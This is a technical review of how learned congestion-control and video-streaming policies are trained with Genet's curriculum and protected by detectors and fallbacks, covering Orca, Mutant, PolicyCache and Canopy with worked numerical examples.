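Genet is a form of curriculum learning, which *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) describes as changing the tasks during training, typically from simpler to more complex. In theory, easy tasks give training a smoother objective, so it can find a roughly good policy before harder tasks complicate the objective. This should make training less likely to get stuck at a mediocre policy that every small change makes worse.

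It isn't obvious which networks count as harder for congestion control. A designer could rank them by a property such as how often the link speed changes, by how badly an existing rule performs on them, or by how far the policy falls short of the best possible result. All three measures can lead to training on networks where no sender could do well, and such training achieves little.

Genet looks for networks on which a rule-based controller does much better than the current policy. For a setting $p$, which specifies ranges for link speed, delay, loss and so on, it computes

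$$\text{Gap}(p) = R(\text{rule}, p) - R(\text{learned}, p),$$

where $R$ is the average reward on networks generated from that setting. This is regret with a single rule as the reference.

Suppose the current policy and BBR have these scores on three settings:

| Setting | Learned policy | BBR | Best possible | Gap to BBR | Gap to best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady link | 90 | 85 | 95 | −5 | 5 |
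| Speed changes every half second | 20 | 22 | 80 | 2 | 60 |
| Speed changes every ten seconds | 50 | 80 | 90 | 30 | 40 |

Genet adds the link that changes every ten seconds to the training because BBR scores 80 there using only what a sender can measure, so the policy can probably improve a lot. The link that changes every half second is the hardest. BBR scores lowest there, and the policy is furthest from the best possible score. But reaching that score, 80, would require knowing the link's speed in advance, which no sender does, and BBR's score of 22 suggests there may be little to gain.

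*Optimizing Learned Networking Rate Adaptation via Guided Reward Reweighting* (Xia et al., 2024) checked this reasoning on 73 random settings for congestion control. Xia and colleagues measured the gap between a partly trained policy and the rule, and between the policy and the best possible result, then trained the policy further on each setting. The policy's improvement had a correlation of 0.88 with the gap to the rule and 0.49 with the gap to the best possible result.

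Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are calculated. The improvement is the later reward minus the current one, and the gap is the rule's reward minus the current one, so a low current reward raises both. But the gap to the best possible result also subtracts the current reward, and it predicted improvement much less well.

A video streaming example from Xia and colleagues shows how a bad choice of training traces can limit improvement. In one set of traces, the speed changed at least every two seconds, and in another it changed every 4 to 15 seconds. The policy was further from the best possible result on the fast-changing set, but training on that set raised its reward there by only 2.6 and made it worse on the other set. Training on the slower-changing set raised the reward there by 10.2 and also helped a little on the fast-changing one.

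The method can miss networks where the rule itself does badly. For example, a policy can beat Cubic on a link with random loss and still waste most of the capacity. When Xia and colleagues varied random loss, their policy was rarely worse than Cubic, so Genet would seldom add lossy links if Cubic were the reference. They suggest comparing the policy with several rules and using the largest gap, much as Hè and colleagues later did when searching for Sage's worst case.

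### Genet's training loop

Genet starts with a mix of networks from the whole range and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the policy for ten iterations on the current mix.
2. It searches for the setting with the largest gap between the rule and the current policy.
3. It adds that setting to the mix with a weight of 0.3 and scales everything already there by 0.7.

The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far and uses the model to predict the gap at untested settings, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tests a setting where the predicted gap is large or the prediction is very uncertain, and updates the model with the result.

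The search makes 15 measurements, each of which runs both controllers on ten networks, for a total of 300 runs. In Xia and colleagues' tests, it found a gap almost as large as the largest among 100 random settings, which would take 2,000 runs to measure. The search starts over in every round because a setting the policy has learned to handle no longer has a large gap. The order of the networks therefore depends on the policy's current weaknesses rather than on a fixed scale of difficulty.

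Genet stops after changing the mix nine times. Each change leaves 70 per cent of the previous mix, so the share of the original mix at the end is

$$0.7^9 \approx 0.04,$$

or about 4 per cent. Xia and colleagues put it at about 10 per cent, and Xia's dissertation repeats that figure, but the share is already down to 8 per cent after seven changes. By the end, the three most recent settings make up 30, 21 and 14.7 per cent of the mix, or nearly two thirds in total. In a batch of 50 networks, only about two come from the original mix.

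A neural network can lose abilities that its training no longer exercises, a problem known as forgetting. Xia and colleagues found only a mild effect. When they reserved a minimum share of training for random networks, a common precaution, the policy's performance got worse. This is good evidence that forgetting didn't cancel out the average gain, but a policy could still have become worse on a few rare kinds of network without much effect on the average.

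More rounds would increase the risk. In their comparison, Hè and colleagues ran Genet for 20 rounds, and retraining made Sage worse on normal traces. If they kept the weight at 0.3, less than 0.1 per cent of the starting mix would have remained.

### Results in simulation and on recordings

Xia and colleagues used 200 new networks from the widest training range to compare Genet with ordinary training. For congestion control, Genet's policy earned 14 to 24 per cent more reward than the ordinarily trained policies, which had no clear ranking among themselves. Training on a narrow range of networks was easier but left out most of the test networks, while training on the widest range covered all of them but produced a poor policy.

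These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward is throughput minus penalties for delay and loss, and a reward of zero has no special meaning. In one test on a real path, Genet's policy earned 46 per cent more reward than Cubic with only 14 per cent more throughput. The simulation results show that Genet is better than ordinary training, but they don't show how much faster a download would be.

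Genet also did better than ordinary training on recorded traces that it had not used in training. Its advantage was 17 to 18 per cent when both methods could train on other recordings from the same sets, whether recordings made up 5 per cent of the ordinary training or all of it. Genet's policy also did better on the recordings when all the policies had trained only on artificial networks.

This last result addresses the failure that Xia and colleagues found with Aurora's original training range. But the recordings, though new to the controllers, may still have fallen within the training range. Most controllers averaged roughly 5 Mbps on the cellular set and 25 to 30 Mbps on the Ethernet set, and the widest training range extended to 100 Mbps.

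Curriculum learning might only speed up training, so that ordinary training would eventually reach the same result. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that starting with easier settings cut training time by 15 to 20 per cent in one version of its task and by about half in another, but the final controllers were no better. Xia and colleagues tested whether longer training would close the gap by giving ordinary training and three other curricula twice as many iterations as Genet. None of them caught up, so Genet's advantage probably isn't just faster training.

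The other curricula added networks according to how often the link speed changed, how badly BBR did, or how far the policy was from the best possible result. Genet also did better than these, so its gain seems to come partly from how it chooses networks, not just from changing the mix over time.

### Results on real paths

Xia and colleagues also tested Genet's policies on five real internet paths, repeating each test at least five times. They give detailed congestion control results for three of the paths.

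| Path | Controller | Throughput (Mbps) | 90th-percentile latency (s) | Loss (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wired to wired | BBR | 164.2 | 0.06 | 9.1 | −36 |
| | Cubic | 158.2 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 104 |
| | Genet | 180.5 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 152 |
| Wired to Wi-Fi | BBR | 0.21 | 3.3 | 4.1 | −1,721 |
| | Cubic | 0.21 | 7.0 | 22.1 | −4,273 |
| | Genet | 0.20 | 6.4 | 2.7 | −3,178 |
| Wired to cellular | BBR | 5.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −706 |
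| | Cubic | 6.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 | −719 |
| | Genet | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −440 |

In Xia and colleagues' table of detailed results, Genet's policy has the best reward on the cellular path and loses to BBR on the Wi-Fi path. These results don't match their explanation that the policy lost on the cellular path because the queue there was deeper than any in its training.

The cellular path seems to have had the deeper queue. Cubic's 6.6 Mbps over 1.4 seconds comes to about 770 packets in flight, and training included buffers of at most 200 packets. The same calculation gives about 125 packets for the Wi-Fi path, so unless the labels in the table are wrong, an unfamiliar queue depth can't explain the loss there.

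Very low speed is another possible cause. All three controllers got about 0.2 Mbps over Wi-Fi, close to the bottom of the widest training range, so training probably included few links that slow. At this speed, a packet takes 60 ms to send, so collecting the 10 to 50 acknowledgements for each decision would take 0.6 to 3 seconds. Because each decision changes the rate only slightly, a long queue would drain very slowly.

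The wired path was also outside the training range, because its speed exceeded 100 Mbps, yet Genet's policy had the highest throughput and the lowest loss there. BBR's reward was low mainly because its 9 per cent loss reduced it by 181 points. Three paths are too few to show how often a policy trained with Genet would fail on the internet, but here too the limits of the training range were a poor guide to where the policy failed.

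### What the settings leave out

Xia and colleagues designed Genet to improve performance within the training range, and they guarantee nothing outside it. If the range ends at 100 Mbps, for example, Genet doesn't optimise the policy for 1 Gbps. They also don't guarantee that the policy will perform well in the worst conditions a search can find.

Genet is also limited to adding networks that its list of settings can describe. In the congestion control experiments, the link speed could change during a run, but the base RTT stayed the same apart from random noise, and a single sender had the link to itself. The search therefore could not find two of the main weaknesses seen in the Sussex tests, difficulty handling a rising base RTT and unfair sharing with other flows.

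A designer could add a jump in base RTT to the training settings. BBR usually recovers from such a jump, so the performance gap between BBR and the learned policy would probably be large, and Genet would add the setting to its training mix. But more training would help only if the policy's inputs let it tell a longer path from a longer queue, and Aurora's latency ratio doesn't.

Competing flows would be harder to add, because Genet measures the gap between the policy's reward and a baseline's for a single flow. If the policy left most of a shared link to Cubic, BBR might earn a much higher reward by taking more than its share. Genet would then favor that link for further training, which could teach the policy to crowd Cubic out. The designer would first have to include fairness in the reward.

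### Other ways of choosing training networks

*Plume* (2023) describes a simpler method for training on recorded traces. Slow connections are often rare in a set of recordings, so a policy trained on randomly chosen traces rarely trains on them. Plume selects these traces more often. If one trace in ten is slow, for example, selecting slow traces as often as all the others combined raises their share from 10 to 50 per cent.

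A common alternative is to keep choosing traces at random but reuse the most informative moments from past runs. This didn't solve the problem in Plume's tests, because the policy still seldom ran on a slow connection and had few such moments to reuse. Choosing traces deliberately instead of at random improved performance on the slow ones without harming overall performance. Plume needs no rule-based controller for comparison, but someone has to know in advance which kind of trace matters, whereas Genet searches for the policy's weaknesses automatically.

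*SABR* (2025), a paper on video streaming, warns that a policy trained with a curriculum like Genet's may forget what it learned earlier when training covers a broad range of conditions. SABR first trains the policy to copy an expert's decisions, then improves it with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore starts from a policy that already behaves sensibly, whereas in Genet it starts from random weights.

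In the most recent work on congestion control, Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on a mix of traces, 20 per cent of them adversarial. They chose the adversarial traces because they degraded Orca's performance, whereas Genet would also have checked whether a rule-based controller could do better on them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the retraining doesn't sacrifice normal performance, but their delay figures partly contradict this. On the artificial traces that served as a normal test, retraining raised Orca's link use from 94.1 to 95.1 per cent and its average queueing delay from 14 to 21 ms. On recorded traces, link use changed by less than one percentage point and delay by less than 1 ms. An extra 7 ms would hardly affect a file transfer, but it could matter to an operator who had chosen Orca for its short queues.

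## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

A policy will eventually meet networks outside its training range, however wide that range is. In their 2019 paper on Aurora, Jay and colleagues suggested detecting when conditions differ greatly from those in training and then switching to a conventional controller as a fallback. They did not build a detector, but three of them built one a year later, though for video streaming rather than congestion control.

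### Three signals of unfamiliar conditions

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares three signals for deciding when to switch from Pensieve, the learned controller that chooses video quality, to a fallback. The fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has already stored.

The novelty detector learns a boundary around most of the training samples and labels any new sample outside it as unfamiliar. Each sample contains the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughput measurements, and the same two figures from several earlier steps. If three samples in a row fall outside the boundary, the fallback takes over.

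Another detector measures disagreement among policies. Rotman and colleagues trained five copies of Pensieve on the same data from different random starting weights. Each copy gives a probability $\pi_i(a)$ for every video quality $a$. The detector drops the two copies furthest from the average and adds up how far the other three are from their own average, $\bar\pi$:

$$U = \sum_i \sum_a \pi_i(a) \ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

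Suppose there are only two qualities, and the copies choose the higher one with probabilities of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Then $U$ is 0.02. If the probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, $U$ is 0.87.

The last detector keeps a single policy but trains five neural networks to estimate the total reward the policy will earn from then on, then measures how much these value estimates differ. Rotman and colleagues included the two disagreement signals because a policy may still act well on unfamiliar inputs, in which case switching would be a mistake.

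Both disagreement detectors trigger the fallback when the variance of $U$ over five steps is too high several times in a row. If $U$ stayed at 0.87, its variance would be zero and neither detector would trigger the fallback, even though the copies disagreed strongly.

### Results for video streaming

Rotman and colleagues used six sets of network traces, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. When the training and test traces came from the same set, Pensieve always beat the fallback. In the 30 pairings where they came from different sets, Pensieve usually lost to the fallback and sometimes to a program that chose the video quality at random.

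All three detectors improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst results on the mismatched pairs. To compare the detectors fairly, Rotman and colleagues had set the thresholds so that they performed equally well on matched traces. Novelty detection gave the best mean and worst-case results. Value disagreement gave the highest maximum, perhaps because it let Pensieve continue on some unfamiliar traces where Pensieve was doing well.

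Policy disagreement did much worse, with a mean below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the copies learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The threshold then had to be so high that the detector missed many unfamiliar conditions.

This signal might work better for congestion control. Amir and colleagues examined copies of Aurora that had earned about the same reward in training but responded differently to heavy loss, where a detector would need them to differ.

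The mismatches in this test were also large and lasted for the whole video. A route change in the middle of a download would give a detector much less time.

### False alarms and missed alarms

On traces that matched its training conditions, Pensieve did worse with the detectors than without them, though still better than the fallback. False alarms caused this loss by switching to the weaker controller unnecessarily. A missed alarm leaves the learned controller running in conditions where it does badly. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed ones.

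Let $q$ be the share of time that a controller spends in unfamiliar conditions, $f$ the share of familiar time lost to false alarms, and $m$ the share of unfamiliar time that the detector misses. Let $L$ and $F$ be the scores of the learned controller and the fallback. Compared with never switching, the average score changes by

$$\Delta = q(1-m)(F_{\text{unfamiliar}} - L_{\text{unfamiliar}}) - (1-q)f(L_{\text{familiar}} - F_{\text{familiar}}).$$

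Suppose the learned controller scores 95 in familiar conditions and 30 in unfamiliar ones, while the fallback scores 85 and 80 respectively. Suppose also that the detector misses 20 per cent of the time spent in unfamiliar conditions and raises false alarms for 10 per cent of the time spent in familiar ones.

| Share of time in unfamiliar conditions | Gain from correct alarms | Loss from false alarms | Net change |
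|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.00 | 0.95 | +1.05 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.99 | −0.59 |

The same detector that raises the average score in one case lowers it when unfamiliar conditions take up only 1 per cent of the time. About 93 per cent of the time spent on the fallback is then a mistake, and the detector would raise the average only if false alarms took up less than 4 per cent of familiar time. An operator might still want it, because it raises the score in unfamiliar conditions from 30 to 70 and lowers the score in familiar ones by about one point.

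A detector can also raise false alarms much more often in congestion control than in video streaming, because a congestion controller makes decisions more frequently. Suppose each familiar sample has a 5 per cent chance of looking new, independently of the others, and three such errors in a row trigger the fallback. A false alarm then occurs about once in 8,400 decisions. That is about every nine hours for a video player that makes a decision every four seconds, but about every four minutes for a congestion controller that makes one every 30 ms.

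Computing time also matters more in congestion control than in video. The novelty detector took about 0.5 ms per decision and the disagreement detectors 3 to 4 ms, which is negligible for video. But Sage has only 10 ms for each decision and already uses about 4 ms of it.

### New conditions with familiar inputs

Pensieve, a learned system for choosing video bitrates, uses throughput measurements that usually change when the network does. A congestion controller's inputs, however, depend partly on its own sending rate, and designers often scale them so that different networks produce similar values. Unfamiliar inputs are therefore an unreliable sign that a congestion control policy is failing.

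| Situation | Inputs compared with training | Is the policy failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora on a 128 Mbps link, using its usual ratios | Familiar | No |
| The same flow, if the detector also receives throughput in Mbps | Unfamiliar | No |
| Astraea after the base RTT jumps from 20 to 200 ms | Mostly familiar, like those from a long queue | Yes |
| A flow that stays at 40 Mbps after its link speeds up to 100 Mbps | Familiar | Yes |

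A detector that received raw throughput would have raised false alarms throughout Aurora's tests on fast links. With Astraea, a detector could instead miss a failure, because training included buffers of up to 16 BDP and a delay ten times the minimum would therefore look familiar. Copies of Astraea trained on the same networks would probably all make the same mistake of slowing the flow down.

The flow that stays at 40 Mbps is harder still, because the sender can detect the failure only by trying another rate.

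### Orca's constant mixture with Cubic

Orca doesn't need an alarm, because Cubic is always involved. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, an early version of the Canopy paper, give the formula that combines the two:

$$W = 2^{2a}\,W_{\text{Cubic}}$$

Here $W_{\text{Cubic}}$ is the window that Cubic computes and $a$ is the neural network's output, between −1 and 1. The network can therefore set the window to anything from a quarter of Cubic's value to four times that value.

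Cubic continues from the new window, so these changes compound. An output of −0.1 reduces the window by only 13 per cent, but ten such outputs in a row reduce it to a quarter of its original size unless Cubic enlarges it in the meantime. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the delay was low and Cubic kept raising the window above 100 packets, but the neural network kept cutting it to below 50. As a result, Orca left much of the link unused for a long time, even though Cubic's increases were correct.

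The neural network can also cancel Cubic's response to a lost packet. An output of 0.26 multiplies the window by 1.43, which undoes Cubic's cut. This is the right response if the loss was random, and it probably explains why Orca tolerates random loss better than Cubic does. But if the loss came from a full buffer, the same output keeps the buffer full.

This helps explain why Orca uses links poorly on long paths and why its share of bandwidth is unpredictable when it competes with Cubic. A conventional controller offers little protection if the neural network can always override it. Jury and ReGuard instead apply hand-written or readable rules, such as Jury's fixed formula, after the neural network produces its output.

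### Mutant's switching among controllers

*Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) uses learning only to choose which existing controller to run. It supports 11 controllers from the Linux kernel, including Cubic, Vegas and BBRv2. Every 10 ms, it selects one from a smaller pool of these controllers. The selected controller starts from the current window, and the others keep their internal state until Mutant selects them again.

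Mutant learns while the flow is running. Its reward is throughput minus a penalty for loss, divided by delay. For each controller $a$, it computes

$$\text{score}_a = \mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\mu_a$ is the reward it expects from that controller under current conditions, $t$ is the number of decisions so far, and $n_a$ is how often it has chosen that controller. It then runs the controller with the highest score.

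The second term favours controllers that Mutant has rarely tried. Suppose that after 1,000 decisions, or ten seconds, Cubic has an expected reward of 0.8 and 900 uses, while Vegas has an expected reward of 0.5 and 20 uses. Cubic scores 0.92 and Vegas 1.33, so Mutant runs Vegas next. Mutant uses these repeated trials instead of an alarm. They can reveal that another controller has become better, but they also make Mutant regularly run controllers that have done badly.

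Pappone and colleagues tested Mutant on emulated wired links of 12 to 96 Mbps, on recordings from 4G and 5G networks, and on real paths within the United States and to Europe. It was consistently among the best controllers and had high throughput. Its delay was 3.85 per cent lower than that of BBR's second version and 3.6 per cent lower than the average for Orca, Sage and two other learned controllers. These gains are small, but Mutant achieved them without the long training that Sage needs.

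Before running Mutant on a network, however, Pappone and colleagues used 100 trial rounds to choose its pool of controllers. Mutant achieved the best reward about 71 per cent of the time with six controllers and 43 per cent with all 11. When a flow suddenly encounters an unfamiliar network, there is no time for such trials, and the old pool may not suit the new network.

Mutant also uses a neural network trained in advance to compress 55 measurements into 16 numbers. Measurements unlike those in the training data could therefore lead to a poor choice of controller, although the controllers are conventional.

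Switching every 10 ms may cause problems on long paths. With an RTT of 100 ms, Mutant makes ten choices before it receives any acknowledgement for packets sent under the first, so it may attribute the results to the wrong controller. In the current version of BBR, the routine for draining the queue takes at least 200 ms, during which Mutant makes 20 decisions. Mutant's good results suggest that these problems were not severe on the tested paths.

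### PolicyCache's return to probing

PolicyCache does not depend on a training range because it learns a new policy within each flow. Tian and colleagues combined a decision tree, which learns quickly from few examples, with a fallback that tries different rates much as Vivace does.

PolicyCache divides time into 30 ms intervals. In one interval it sets the window 2.5 per cent above its current size, and in another 2.5 per cent below, in random order. It scores both with a simplified version of Vivace's utility function,

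$$u = x\left(1 - 900\,\frac{d(RTT)}{dt} - 11L\right),$$

where $x$ is the sending rate and $L$ the loss rate. The direction with the higher utility becomes the correct answer for the measurements that preceded the trial, and the tree learns from this example.

While the fallback is in control, it waits for the results of two such pairs and changes the window only if a majority favours one direction. While the tree is in control, it chooses a direction immediately, and the trial results arrive later as a check on its choice. In both cases, PolicyCache updates a score $p$ for the tree:

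$$p \leftarrow 0.9p + 0.1c,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the tree's choice matched the trial and 0 if it didn't. The tree controls the flow while $p$ is above 0.65. Starting from a perfect score of 1, five wrong choices in a row bring $p$ down to 0.59 and return control to the fallback. Starting from 0.5, four correct choices bring it up to 0.67.

This trigger depends on how the network responds, so it can detect failures that novelty detectors miss. If a flow is using 40 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link, the faster trial always has the higher utility, and a tree that slows down soon loses control. A jump in the base RTT should affect only the trials during which it happens, because the utility function penalises increases in RTT rather than high RTT. The drawback is that the sending rate never stops varying.

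The tree also has its own way of responding to change. It adds a new branch only when it has enough examples to be confident that the branch helps. The required advantage in information gain, a measure of how much a branch improves predictions, is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for a choice between two directions, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance of error. With Tian and colleagues' setting of $10^{-7}$ for $\delta$, this is 0.40 after 50 examples and 0.20 after 200. If recent examples start to differ from older ones, the tree grows an alternative branch and switches to it once it predicts better.

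### When PolicyCache's learned policy takes over

To test the switching, Tian and colleagues changed a link's speed every 20 seconds. The tree's score passed the threshold within one to two seconds of each change, after 10 to 30 examples. PolicyCache then reached the new speed much faster than Vivace or its own fallback running alone.

On a steady link, the score settled at about 0.5. Once a flow fills the link, noise determines which trial does better, so no policy can predict the result better than chance. PolicyCache therefore uses the fallback in steady conditions and the learned policy when conditions change. Jay and colleagues suggested the reverse, but PolicyCache's approach works because its learned policy comes from the same flow a few seconds earlier.

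In Tian and colleagues' single-flow tests, PolicyCache used most of the link with little added delay at all speeds from 10 to 600 Mbps. In their ten 60-second transfers from Seoul to London over the internet, PolicyCache averaged 1,187 Mbps, compared with 545 for Cubic, 462 for Vivace and 237 for Orca. BBR was faster but added much more delay. PolicyCache used about 2 per cent of a processor core.

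PolicyCache's fairness results are harder to interpret. Across 100 emulated networks, Tian and colleagues counted a controller as a winner if its Jain's index was at least 90 per cent of the best and it used more than 70 per cent of the link. PolicyCache won on 94 per cent of the networks and BBR on 81 per cent. But if the best index is 1, a controller can still win when one of two flows gets twice the throughput of the other. The networks were also within the other learned controllers' training range, so the comparison doesn't show how much fairness each controller loses outside that range.

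Short flows may gain little from PolicyCache. It starts each flow with three artificial examples labelled "increase" and triples its step size to 7.5 per cent. If a flow starts with 10 packets in flight and grows by one such step every 60 ms, it needs about three seconds to reach the 333 packets that fill a 100 Mbps path with a 40 ms RTT, and many downloads would finish before then.

The fallback also has a limit, because when more than about 9 per cent of packets are lost, the utility is negative and the lower rate always scores better, even if the loss is random.

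### What Canopy's certificates cover

The verification that *Canopy* builds into training measures how close a controller is to satisfying a property, so that training can improve the result. Yang and colleagues applied the method to Orca with two properties:

- For performance, the window must not grow if queueing delay has been above 75 per cent of its normalised range for several steps, and must not shrink if it has been below 25 per cent.
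- For robustness, an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

The method passes a whole range of inputs through the neural network. If a unit multiplies its input by −2, for example, inputs between 0.8 and 1.0 give outputs between −2.0 and −1.6. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that contains every window the controller could choose for those inputs. If the entire range satisfies the property, the calculation proves that the property holds for all those inputs. Yang and colleagues call this proof a certificate.

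The calculated range can be wider than the true one. Suppose one unit outputs $x$ and another outputs $-x$, where $x$ is between 0.8 and 1.0. Their sum is always zero, but the method treats them separately and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Yang and colleagues reduce this error by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges, 5 in training and 50 in testing. Even then, a controller can satisfy a property without getting a certificate for it.

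During training, the controller receives an extra reward equal to the fraction of the range that satisfies the property. For example, if the window must not grow and the calculated change is between −6 and +2 packets, the extra reward is 0.75. This reward makes up a quarter of the total, and Orca's usual reward makes up the rest.

Yang and colleagues tested the new controllers on 22 traces with changing link speeds, although all the training links had constant speeds.

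| Property | Steps with a full certificate | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Don't grow the window when delay is high | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times Orca's share |
| Don't shrink the window when delay is low | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times Orca's share |
| Ignore small errors in delay | 44–70% | Orca's share was below 5% |

The performance training also shortened queues. With a 5 BDP buffer, 95th-percentile delay was 29 to 78 per cent lower than Orca's, though link use fell by 7.5 per cent on the most variable links. When Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5 per cent to the delay measurements, link use fell by as much as 18 per cent with Orca and by at most 2 per cent with the controller trained for robustness.

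Each certificate covers a single decision, since covering a sequence would require a model of how the network responds. It allows the queueing delay to vary but keeps the other inputs, such as throughput and loss, at their measured values. Neither property concerns fairness between flows.

A sender that switched to Cubic whenever a certificate was missing would switch frequently, often when nothing was wrong, because even the new controller lacked a full certificate for the high-delay property in a third to a half of all steps.

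The properties can also be wrong for the path. If the path has become longer, an out-of-date minimum RTT can make queueing delay seem high. The performance property then prevents the sender from enlarging its window, even though it should. A controller certified to satisfy this property at every step would be certain to make this mistake.

### When the fallback does worse

Even a correct alarm helps only if the fallback does better than the learned controller under the new conditions. An alarm would have been correct on the two satellite paths between Seattle and New York in the Sussex tests, because Astraea never trained with a changing base RTT. Judging by each controller's goodput when it ran alone, switching from Astraea to Cubic would have gained about 40 percentage points of capacity on the path with laser links and lost about 17 on the bent-pipe path. BBRv3 would have been a good fallback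 on both paths, and also a good choice from the start, without Astraea or a detector.

Random loss is the clearest reason not to use Cubic as a fallback. In tests by Jay and colleagues on a 30 Mbps link with 1 per cent random loss, Cubic left much of the capacity unused, while Aurora used most of it. At the same loss rate on a 100 Mbps path with a 40 ms RTT, a full window of 333 packets would lose about three per round trip, so Cubic would keep cutting its window.

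The slowdown is easiest to estimate for Reno, which Cubic resembles when windows are small. If Reno's window grows from $W/2$ to $W$ between losses, Reno sends about $3W^2/8$ packets between losses. With one loss in every 100 packets, $W$ is about 16 and the average window is about 12, so the throughput is only 3.7 Mbps.

Aurora still performed well at 8 per cent random loss, although its training range was only 0 to 5 per cent. A novelty detector could correctly flag these conditions as unfamiliar, but switching to Cubic in response would ruin a flow that was performing well. BBRv3 isn't a safe fallback here either, because it tolerates little loss, and Vivace adapts slowly on long paths. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is not enough to determine which of these fallbacks to use, whereas Mutant can try several and keep the one that works.

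The fallback also starts from the window that the learned controller leaves. Suppose a failing policy has reduced the window to 11 packets on the 100 Mbps path, as Sage did on a different link in one of ReGuard's tests. Cubic's usual growth curve would take about nine seconds to get from there to 333 packets. Doubling the window every round trip, as a new connection does, would take about 0.2 seconds, but it may overfill the buffer if the path really has become slow.
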